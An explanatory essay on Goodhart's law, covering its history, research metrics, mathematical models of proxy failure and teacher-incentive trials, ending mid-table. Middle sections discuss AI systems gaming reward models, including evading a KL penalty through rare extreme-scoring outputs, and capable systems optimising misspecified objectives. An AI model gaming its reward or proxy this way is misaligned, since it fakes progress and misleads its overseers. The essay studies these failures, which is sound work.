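# Goodhart's law and proxy measures in research: theorem counts, test scores, publication counts and the goals they stand for

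## Proxies, goals and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people turn it into a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. People now apply it to school tests, police statistics, academic publishing and the training of artificial intelligence (AI). It matters to research because nobody can measure understanding or discovery directly, so universities, funders and journals count theorems, papers and citations instead.

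An early case comes from Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas. Around 1970, the schools there hired outside contractors to give extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, and paid the contractors according to how much each child's score rose on an achievement test. The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the case in a paper from the 1970s, reprinted as Campbell (2011). The contractors taught the children the answers to specific questions on the final test, which raises scores but teaches children very little else. An outside evaluator discovered this. The contractors argued in their defence that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test.

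### The terms

The schools' *goal* was for the children to learn. A goal is wanted for its own sake and is hard to measure. The test score was a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the goal. A proxy becomes a *target* when someone attaches rewards, selection or training to it, as the schools did when they tied the contractors' pay to the score. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard people or machines then work or select for a high value of the proxy. A contractor whose fee depends on the score is under more optimisation pressure than a salaried teacher who just wants the class to do well.

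*Gaming* means raising the proxy in ways that do nothing for the goal. Drilling children on the answers to the actual test is plainly gaming. Tutoring them on similar questions from other tests is less clear, because it may well teach some arithmetic, and Campbell remarks that people were still arguing over whether contractors could do it. He also reports rumours of giving the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that the later gain would look larger, and of admitting only the lowest scorers. Some of those children had just had a bad day and would do better the next time whatever anyone taught them, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

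An *audit measure* is a second measure of the same goal with no reward attached. In Texarkana, a different test of the same subjects would have worked as one if the contractors had not seen it and were not paid for its results. If scores rise on the rewarded measure but stay flat on the audit measure, the gain probably doesn't reflect progress toward the goal.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that people still need proxies to make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. His examples include test scores for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research. He also describes an academic department that maximises its publication count. At first, its research improves along with the count. Later, because time is limited, the department sacrifices originality and significance, which the count leaves out, and publishes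 many variations of one paper.

Goodhart's law concerns proxies that were good guides until somebody relied on them. It doesn't cover proxies that were poor guides from the start, such as a step count used to measure how much a swimmer exercises.

### Three statements of the law

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he made his remark. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many of them set targets for a monetary aggregate, the total of a defined kind of money, such as cash plus certain bank deposits. Goodhart's own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), explains that each country picked the aggregate that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but Goodhart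 was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever aggregate a country had chosen as its target.

McIntyre (2000) cites a British reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset. If the central bank restricts one kind of deposit, banks and their customers move to another kind that the target doesn't cover. Spending continues as before, and the targeted total no longer tracks it.

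Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his paper on British monetary management, in the 1976 conference volume, as the first reference to the law. In the reprint in *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) calls Britain's experience with its new monetary policy of 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". The law was that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when authorities put pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when a policy changes, so relationships observed under the old policy are no guide to the new one. Goodhart thinks his law is somewhat wider, because an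 authority that has set itself a target also wants to be seen to hit it, and may ignore it when the people it regulates manipulate the figures.

Campbell reached a similar idea through the evaluation of social programmes. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that Campbell and Goodhart noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. In Campbell's version, the more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the figure, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" they meant to track. He counted these two effects as separate laws.

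Campbell's police example shows corruption of both the measure and the work being measured. Some American departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could distort the rate by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the crime. Campbell also cites the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who found burglars bargaining for lighter sentences by confessing to other, unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars had not committed the crimes they confessed to. If so, the bargains corrupted justice as well as the clearance rate.

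Changing the indicator did not necessarily help. An employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled got hurried, ineffective interviews. Rating them by the number of people they placed led them to concentrate on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglect those who most needed the service. Similarly, when Soviet planners set goals by weight, a nail factory made the largest nails, and when they set goals by number, it made the smallest. Yet Campbell notes that both figures had been useful summaries of a factory's output before they became official goals.

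The British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the spread of auditing in British universities. McIntyre notes that she was restating an idea from an essay by Keith Hoskin. The sentence is about examinations. In the surrounding passage, which Unintended Consequences' blog essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* quotes in part, Strathern discusses a 1792 proposal to mark all examination answers with numbers. Once people could measure performance, she says, they could set targets for it. She adds that the more everyone expects good examination results, the worse the examination becomes at distinguishing between candidates.

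The three statements describe different failures, though people treat them as one law. In Goodhart's, a statistical regularity breaks down, which can happen without anyone cheating, since moving money into a new type of account is legal. In Campbell's, people corrupt a process, so that policing or teaching itself gets worse. In Strathern's, a measure loses its meaning. Suppose every school teaches the syllabus well and nearly every pupil gets the top mark. The marks no longer separate strong pupils from weak ones, so Strathern's statement holds. But teaching has not been corrupted in the way that worried Campbell, and the pupils may have learned more than in any previous year.

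The claims also differ in strength. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend to" collapse. Campbell wrote that the more an indicator is used, the more it is subject to corruption. Strathern's version has no qualification, which is perhaps why it is the easiest to remember and the hardest to defend. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest that wider use may have left the term ambiguous. They offer a definition that covers most cases, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Under this definition, the evidence has to show that the relationship once held, that it then failed, and that optimisation caused the failure.

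### What the research measures stand for

| Measure | What it records | Goal it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | One mathematical statement with a proof | Mathematical understanding |
| Paper | One published piece of research | A finding that others can use |
| Citation | One reference to a paper in a later work | The paper's influence on later research |
| h-index | A researcher's papers and their citations, in one number | The researcher's contribution over a career |
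| Journal impact factor | Average citations to a journal's recent articles | The quality of the journal, and often of each article in it |
| Test score | Marks for a pupil's answers to a set of questions | What the pupil has learned |
| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of tasks that an AI system completes correctly | The system's ability at that kind of work in general |

A researcher's *h-index* is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Someone with five papers cited 50, 18, 6, 4 and 2 times has an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations but fewer than five have at least five. A mathematician who publishes only one paper can't have an h-index above 1, however famous the paper is. A journal's *impact factor* for a given year is the number of citations that year to anything it published in the previous two years,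 divided by the number of research and review articles it published in those two years. If a journal published 200 such articles in 2024 and 2025 combined, and everything it published in those years received 600 citations in 2026, its impact factor for 2026 is 3.

Some measures are based on other measures. Citations are a proxy for influence, and the impact factor averages citations across a journal. A hiring committee that judges an article by the journal it appeared in is using an even less direct measure of that article. Each step can introduce another difference between the measure and the goal.

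Many mathematicians see a theorem as largely a sign of understanding. The entry for theorems still looks odd beside the rest, since mathematicians seem to want theorems for their own sake.

### Theorems, proofs and proof checkers

A *theorem* is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. A *proof* is an argument in which every step follows from definitions, from axioms (the starting assumptions) or from earlier theorems, so that anyone who accepts those must accept the conclusion. One example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the list must be missing a prime.

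Mathematicians write proofs for one another in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and they skip steps that a trained reader can supply. In a *formal proof*, every step is written out in a logical language with fixed rules, so a computer can check each one.

Lean is a widely used programming language and checker for such proofs. The user first types the statement, which for Euclid's theorem might be that for every natural number n there is a prime p at least as large as n. The user then writes the proof, using short commands called tactics to have Lean fill in routine steps instead of writing out every inference by hand. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic, and Lean rejects the proof if there is a gap. Mathlib is the large shared library of mathematics that volunteers have formalised in Lean. It contains definitions, such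 as that of a prime number, and many proved theorems, so an author can cite a standard result instead of proving it again from the axioms.

### When a machine produces the proxy

For most of history, the number of theorems proved was a fair guide to mathematical understanding, because finding a proof usually meant understanding why the theorem was true. Whoever found Euclid's argument, for example, could hardly have missed why there are infinitely many primes. This is *joint production*, in which the same work yields both the proxy and the goal, much as raising sheep yields both wool and mutton. The amount of wool produced is a fair guide to the supply of mutton as long as all wool comes from sheep. It stops being a reliable guide once a factory starts making synthetic wool, even if that wool is excellent.

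By 2026, machines were proving theorems faster than people could understand the results, so the number of theorems proved may no longer indicate how much mathematics people understand. A machine's proof can be correct, with no gaming by anyone, and still leave no person who understands the result. That would be closer to the broken regularity Goodhart described than to the corruption Campbell described. However, people may learn as much from reading a machine's proof as they once did from finding their own.

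The evidence in the founding texts is too limited to settle this. Goodhart had data from a handful of countries, with an oil shock in the middle of the period. Campbell called his own evidence "predominantly anecdotal", and anecdotes overrepresent failures because people rarely tell stories about targets that work. His paper also includes a case that fits his law poorly. He says the American cost-of-living index is regularly used in political decisions, but later lists it among the indicators that seem fairly resistant to distortion. He wanted researchers to find out why.

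Better evidence exists, but each kind has limits. A mathematical model can show exactly which assumptions make a proxy fail, but not whether those assumptions hold in a school or a mathematics department. A randomised trial assigns the incentive by chance, so a difference between the groups can be attributed to it. Most trials are short, however, and the stakes are modest. Experiments on AI systems can apply far more pressure than any employer could, and the experimenter can often score the goal as well as the proxy, but an AI system, unlike a professor, has no reputation to lose. Rule changes in real schools, hospitals and universities affect careers and large sums of money, but they usually coincide with several other changes. The publication record covers decades and millions of papers, but it doesn't measure understanding. The main evidence about understanding comes from mathematicians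 themselves, who can say what they wanted from a theorem.

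## Mathematical models of when a measure fails

The simplest model treats a proxy as the goal plus an error. A piece of research has true value V, but a committee sees only its score M = V + E, where E is the error. The committee ranks all the research by M and keeps the highest-scoring pieces. Nobody in this model cheats or reacts to the ranking, so any failure comes from selection alone.

### Selecting on a noisy proxy

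Suppose 1,000 papers compete for a prize. Quality (V) and luck (E) are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1. Their sum, M, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the winner scores about 4.6 on M. Quality and luck contribute equally to the variation in M, so on average each contributes half of the winning score, or about 2.3.

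A committee that takes the score at face value will overestimate the winning paper, which is only half as good as its score indicates. But choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random. A paper drawn at random would have a V of 0 on average, and a perfect judge would find one with a V of about 3.24. The paper chosen by the noisy score has roughly 70% of that V.

As selection gets stricter, quality keeps rising, though the gap between score and quality widens. The top-scoring paper out of a million would have an M of about 6.9 and a V of about 3.4. Selection helps less when the proxy is worse. If the error has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the top-scoring paper out of 1,000 would have an M of about 10.2 but a V of only about 1.0.

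The proxy does become less able to separate the top scorers from one another. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that with normal errors the correlation between goal and measure among the top scorers shrinks to zero as selection becomes stricter, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. They found that the goal still rises without limit as long as it varies more than the error. They call this the benign form of the law.

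Even with bell curves, V can fall as M rises if the error varies more than the goal and the worst papers tend to get the largest errors in their favor. But in that case M and V were negatively correlated from the start, so M is just a bad proxy, which Goodhart's law doesn't cover.

### Errors with heavy tails

These reassuring results depend on the bell curve, which makes very large errors very rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Among draws from a standard normal distribution that exceed 4, fewer than 1% also exceed 5. If instead the chance that an error exceeds x is proportional to 1/x³, an example of a power law, about half of the errors that exceed 4 also exceed 5, and about half of those that exceed 40 also exceed 50.

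The meaning of a very high score depends on how heavy the tails of the value V and the error E are. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explain this by looking for the most likely way to reach a high total. With bell curves, V and E are most likely both fairly high, because an extreme value of either one is much less probable. With heavy tails, a high total nearly always comes from one very large component, and if the error has the heavier tail, that component is nearly always the error.

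Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* about a goal V and an independent error E. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average V of the selected items falls back to the population average as the selection threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected items grows without limit.

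An example shows how quickly the benefit can disappear. Let V be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the average paper scores 0.5. In the first column of results below, the error has an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2. In the second, it follows a power law with a minimum of 0.1, and its probability of exceeding any larger x is (0.1/x)^2.5.

| Share of papers kept, by score | Average V, exponential error | Average V, power-law error |
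|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.001% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

With exponential error, increasing selection helps up to a point and then has no further effect. With power-law error, it helps a great deal at first, but almost all of the gain is lost as selection increases further. Experimenters have also measured this rise and fall in AI systems. Across all papers, the power-law proxy has the higher correlation with V, 0.89 against 0.82 for the exponential one, so a committee that compared the two on ordinary papers would choose the proxy that fails under heavy selection.

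A weak paper needs a larger error than a strong one to clear the same threshold. If errors follow a power law, papers that need a larger error also overshoot the threshold by more on average. So among papers that clear a high threshold, the weak ones tend to have higher scores, and the correlation between M and V turns negative.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from such cases. If the goal and the proxy have a correlation of ρ, keeping a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That limit is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough and cautious. For the power-law column above, it gives a limit of about half, but the average keeps improving until about the top tenth. Hiring committees and prize juries routinely select a much smaller share than a tenth.

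Developers of AI systems often penalise an optimiser for straying far from ordinary behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty doesn't reliably help when the error in the proxy measure is heavy-tailed. A system can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce an output whose score is far too high. This can make its average score as high as you like while the divergence stays close to zero, with no progress towards the goal.

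### When the goal itself falls

So far the worst outcome has been wasted effort, because selecting for a high M can't push the average V below where it began if V and E are independent. One reader objected to the word "catastrophic" in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* because ending up where you started isn't very bad. The post's reply was that a company that trains an AI system and gets no benefit has still failed, and that an untrained system may already be dangerous.

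Selection can do actual harm only if the size of the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which low-value items are the most likely to have very large errors. Selecting for high scores then selects for low value, and the average V goes to its minimum. Oddly, V falls faster in this case when the error's tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built an example in which V falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

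These papers define the "weak" and "strong" forms of the law differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when the correlation among top scorers is near zero and strong when that correlation is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi later call it weak when the goal stays below its maximum and strong only when the goal is driven to its minimum. The case in the table's power-law column is strong under the earlier definition and weak under the later one.

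El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. The measure used to choose between versions of the system underestimated how far the user's taste would drift towards what the system had already shown. Across 100,000 candidate versions, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They say that this simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a feedback loop can produce the heavy-tailed errors that the theorems require. Citations could plausibly have a similar loop, because researchers find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so an early lucky citation may bring many more.

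Several readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* thought the assumption of independence was the model's weakest point. One gave the example of an expert who judges written proposals. The expert's opinion is a good guide to ordinary proposals, but not to one written with superhuman skill at manipulation, and that failure does not resemble random noise. Another reader described a case in which ordinary items have normally distributed errors and outstanding items have none. The highest scores then all come from ordinary items with large positive errors, and the average V of the selected items levels off at a modest value when it would otherwise have kept rising.

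These results are hard to apply in practice because the outcome depends on the most extreme errors, which nobody has seen yet. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't locate the breaking point in advance and so need a principled limit on optimisation. The theorems support their premise well. Their further claim, that the harmful case is plausibly the default, is less secure because it rests mostly on not knowing how the errors are distributed. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two openly available reward models (AI systems trained to predict human ratings) gave to sampled text and found them mostly consistent with light tails.

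### Four ways the relationship breaks

The model M = V + E covers only selection, which is one of four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. Their examples mostly concern wind speeds, school tests and cobras, but each mechanism has a counterpart in research.

*Regressional* failure affects every inexact measure, because selecting for the proxy also selects for whatever makes the proxy differ from the goal. For example, a foundation that gives an award to the year's most cited paper will usually pick a good paper that was also lucky in its timing.

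*Extremal* failure happens when selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Among mathematicians who publish between one and five papers a year, the more productive ones may well be contributing more. A university can infer very little from that pattern about somebody who publishes eighty. The university may have fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, or a different process may produce the papers at that level. For example, a laboratory head's name may go on every paper the laboratory produces.

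In *causal* failure, the person in charge acts on the proxy and breaks its connection with the goal. For example, if conference organisers invite researchers who write strong papers to speak, invitations are a fair sign of quality. A department that notices this and pays for all its staff to speak at conferences will raise the number of talks without improving the papers. Everyone may have acted in good faith, but the department mistook an effect of quality for a cause.

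*Adversarial* failure requires somebody else with their own aims. If a hiring committee announces that it will count citations, a group of applicants can agree to cite one another. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where people exploit a measure they know the committee will use from cases where the committee itself has given them a reason to exploit it. They call the latter the cobra effect, after a perhaps legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A university produces a cobra effect if it pays a bonus per paper and researchers respond by dividing one result into four papers.

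Averaging several independent measures reduces the effect of luck, so it helps with regressional failure, but it helps much less when applicants can game all the measures at once.

### Proxies that leave something out

Some proxies fail mainly because they omit part of the goal, rather than because they measure it noisily. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, only some of which the proxy includes. Increasing any attribute makes the world better but uses up some limited resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

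Their example is a website that ranks content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site's value is the sum of these four attributes, none of which can go below zero, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement only. If the site starts with 1 unit of each measured attribute and 7 units of each unmeasured one, its value is 16. As the optimiser shifts resources towards the measured attributes, the value first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The value then falls to about 14.1, as the optimiser continues until the site has about 7.1 units of each measured attribute and none of the others. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1.

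The harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem assumes that change in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable, a condition they call compactness. Under this condition, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually makes the outcome worse than any chosen level, provided some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Neth thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak, because the floor may be high enough to prevent any loss. If the website had started with all four attributes at 3, for a value of 12, the final 14.1 would have been an improvement. It is also too strong, because it excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's alternative, called Actual Balance, requires only that some omitted feature be so important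 that any state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Full optimisation of the proxy must then end in a worse state than it started from. For a department that counts papers, the condition is that any number of papers with no significance would be worse than what it publishes now, which seems hard to deny. But the result concerns only the end point, not how soon the decline begins.

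Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion about very capable AI systems with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They compare such a system with one that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, such as an untrained robot, which will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing a badly specified objective might rearrange the world to satisfy that objective. Under the paper's conditions, writing an objective good enough to prevent this would take an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. Moderately limiting the system's capability, by contrast, gives results that are both safe and good. As capability increases, results therefore improve and then worsen, as they do with increasing selectivity.

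Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The optimiser can be made to leave every attribute the proxy omits as it is, or people can keep revising the proxy to include whatever currently matters most. Combining the two leads to the best possible state in their model. Neth replies that both remedies require people to track things they used a proxy to avoid measuring, and more modestly suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse, though some damage will have happened by the time people stop.

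A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* raised a more basic objection. In this model, improving one attribute always uses resources that could have gone to another, so no change can improve everything at once. In real life, many changes do. For example, a mathematician who finds a simpler definition may prove more theorems and understand them better.

### Paying for one task out of two

Economists have studied a case that the models above leave out, in which the optimiser is a paid employee who decides how to divide their time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. School reforms later tested both predictions.

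In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, which a test measures, and into higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The teacher will do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, out of interest or professional pride. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

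Here B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the teacher's cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how steeply the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the teacher does more of it. If the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus is smaller.

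Suppose both benefits equal 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 1, the full value of the measured work. If they compete for time and the ratio is 0.5, the best bonus drops to 0.5. As the ratio approaches 1 and the tasks become interchangeable uses of the same hours, the best bonus approaches zero. The employer then does best to pay a plain salary, even though it can measure one of the two tasks perfectly. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the formula gives a negative bonus.

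Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home contractor makes a starker case for a plain salary. Some of the contractor's work, such as attention to detail, can't be measured, but the job is worth nothing without it. Finishing on time can be measured. The contractor is content to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the owner can simply ask for a sensible division. If there is any bonus for speed, however small, each hour spent on detail reduces the contractor's pay, so all the effort goes into speed and the job is worthless. A flat fee is therefore best, even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk. In research, careful checking corresponds to attention to detail, and papers correspond to speed.

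These results assume that the employer can only adjust pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider changing the jobs themselves, and conclude that an employer should put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the others into another job with weak ones. For example, a laboratory might pay a sequencing technician by output and a theorist a fixed salary. An employer can also not tell workers in advance which task it will reward, which makes gaming harder but exposes cautious workers to more risk.

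As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies finding that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. This pattern fits the model, but it is only a correlation, and it concerns selling components rather than research.

People who cite the model tend to leave out the case where C₁₂ is negative, which means that work on the measured task makes the unmeasured task easier. With a ratio of −0.5, the best bonus in the example is 1.5, which is more than the measured work is worth by itself. So the model supports strong rewards for the measured task when the two tasks help each other, and weak rewards or none when they compete.

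### Effort in the wrong direction

A bonus can also fail without drawing effort away from anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a model by George Baker in which an imperfect performance measure leads people to misdirect their effort, so employers do better with weaker incentives than standard theory suggests. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker expressed the problem as the angle between two arrows. One arrow shows how much each kind of effort adds to the goal, and the other shows how much it adds to the proxy. The cosine of the angle is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

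Suppose a unit of effort on proving adds 3 to mathematical understanding and 1 to the theorem count, while a unit of effort on explaining adds 4 to understanding and nothing to the count. The cosine of the angle between (3, 4) and (1, 0) is 0.6. Suppose too that each kind of effort costs a mathematician half the square of its amount, regardless of effort on the other task, and that nobody explains anything without being paid for it. The ideal amounts of effort would produce a net benefit of 12.5. The best payment per theorem is 3, which produces a net benefit of 4.5, or 36% of the ideal. This fraction is the square of the cosine. Doubling the payment to 6 leads to so much effort on proofs that its cost cancels the gain in understanding, and the net benefit is zero.

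Baker's measure explains why a high correlation between proxy and goal is poor evidence that the proxy will make a good target. That depends on whether the actions that raise the proxy also raise the goal. For example, citations and influence may rise and fall together over the years as a field goes in and out of fashion. But no researcher caused that correlation, so it isn't evidence of what a researcher will do when offered money for citations.

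### Bad methods without bad intentions

People in these pay models respond to rewards. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), showed that research can get worse even if nobody does. They simulated a population of laboratories that test hypotheses and publish the results. Each laboratory has its own habitual level of effort. More effort leads to fewer false positives (results that appear to confirm a false hypothesis) but also to fewer studies. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a laboratory with a strong publication record founds a new one, which inherits its founder's methods with small random changes.

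In the simulation, careless laboratories publish more, so they have more descendants. Over the generations, effort declines and a growing share of published findings is false, even though no laboratory cheats or changes its methods to get ahead.

In their model, a laboratory's false-positive rate is W / (1 + (1 − W)e), where W is its chance of detecting a true effect and e is its effort. With W at 0.8 and e at 75, the rate is 5%, the conventional standard in many sciences. If e drops to 1, the rate rises to 67%. If one in ten of the tested hypotheses is true, this drop in effort raises the share of positive findings that are false from 36% to 88%, even though the laboratory is still just as likely to detect a true effect.

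Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories repeat one another's studies, and those whose findings failed lost reputation. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The result depends on their assumptions that careful work is slower and that success depends largely on volume. A field in which careful laboratories attract better students, or in which checking a result is quick and certain, might evolve differently. But in the simulation, integrity doesn't protect research from its own measures, because honest people who keep to their methods can still be replaced by equally honest people with worse ones.

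### Joint production

Nearly all these failures require something that makes the proxy diverge from the goal, whether an extreme error, a limited resource or competition for somebody's time. Joint production, where one kind of work yields both the proxy and the goal, is the limiting case of a negative C₁₂. Paying for the proxy is then a good way to achieve the goal, as long as the method of production doesn't change.

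Suppose, for illustration, that mathematicians prove ten theorems a year and each adds one unit of human understanding. A machine then proves a hundred theorems a year, all correct, but each adds only 0.05 units.

| Who proves the theorems | Theorems | Units of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 10 | 10 |
| People and the machine | 110 | 15 |
| The machine only | 100 | 5 |

The theorem count rises at least tenfold in both of the new cases. Understanding rises from 10 to 15 if the machine's work is added to what people already do, but falls to 5 if it replaces their work. The count differs by less than a tenth between these cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

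Between the two extremes, the outcome depends on how much human work the machine displaces. With these numbers, total understanding rises as long as people still prove more than five of their ten theorems. The outcome also depends on how much people learn from each machine proof. If they learned 0.1 units instead of 0.05, complete replacement would leave understanding unchanged, and if they learned more than 0.1, understanding would rise.

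The illustration also implies that funders should change what they pay for theorems. When only people proved theorems, a reward for each theorem bought one unit of understanding. The same reward for a machine's theorem buys a twentieth of a unit, and it gives everyone who can use a machine a reason to stop proving theorems by hand.

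## Randomised trials with teachers, pupils and workers

The clearest test of Goodhart's law is a randomised trial with an audit measure. A lottery decides which schools can earn a reward for test scores, and pupils in both groups of schools also take a second test with no reward attached. Researchers can then compare the groups to see whether the reward changed anything, and use the second test to check whether pupils learned more. If Texarkana had used a lottery, regression to the mean would have raised scores in both groups and so cancelled out in the comparison.

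These trials report effects in standard deviations of pupils' scores. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers in rural western Kenya. A lottery picked 50 of 100 primary schools that the education ministry considered especially in need of help. Teachers of the upper grades won prizes if their school had some of the best or most improved results in the government's district exams. The prizes, which included suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, and there were enough for 24 of the 50 schools. To deter schools from raising their average by keeping weak pupils at home on exam day, the designers gave absent pupils a lower mark than they would have got by guessing.

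Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, found that by the second year the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on this formula. About two-thirds of the gain came from persuading more enrolled pupils to sit the exam. Participation rose 7 percentage points, while the dropout rate stayed the same. The other third came from an increase of about 0.14 standard deviations in the marks of pupils who took the exam.

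The charity also set its own exam, which was not linked to the prizes. In the second year, the effect on that exam was −0.02, practically zero. Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time. Three-quarters of those interviewed said they were setting more homework, but their pupils' reports showed no difference from other schools. Exam preparation sessions did increase. Pupils in the prize schools also improved more on hard multiple-choice questions than on questions that required a written answer, probably because teachers in these sessions tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank.

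These results are weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than they first appear. The rise in exam marks is statistically significant only by a lenient test, and the difference between the effects on the two exams isn't significant. The charity also changed its exam from multiple-choice, like the government's, in the first year to mostly written-in answers in the second. The effect was about 0.05 on both exams in the first year, but the effect on the charity's exam disappeared in the second. Teachers may have become better at exploiting the scheme, or the new format may have failed to measure skills that the old one rewarded.

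No measurable outcome got worse, either. In terms of the multitask model, the teachers seem to have added preparation sessions without cutting back on their ordinary teaching. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that the sessions may have helped poorer pupils, since richer pupils already had access to such sessions.

### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

A larger trial in India had a more encouraging result. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on their own pupils' progress in mathematics and Telugu, the local language. In another 100, bonuses depended on the whole school's progress, and the last 100 had no bonuses. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary, close to the value of a prize for a winning teacher in Kenya.

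After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in Telugu. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although teachers knew they would earn no bonus for those subjects.

| Trial, second year | Effect on rewarded tests | Effect on unrewarded tests |
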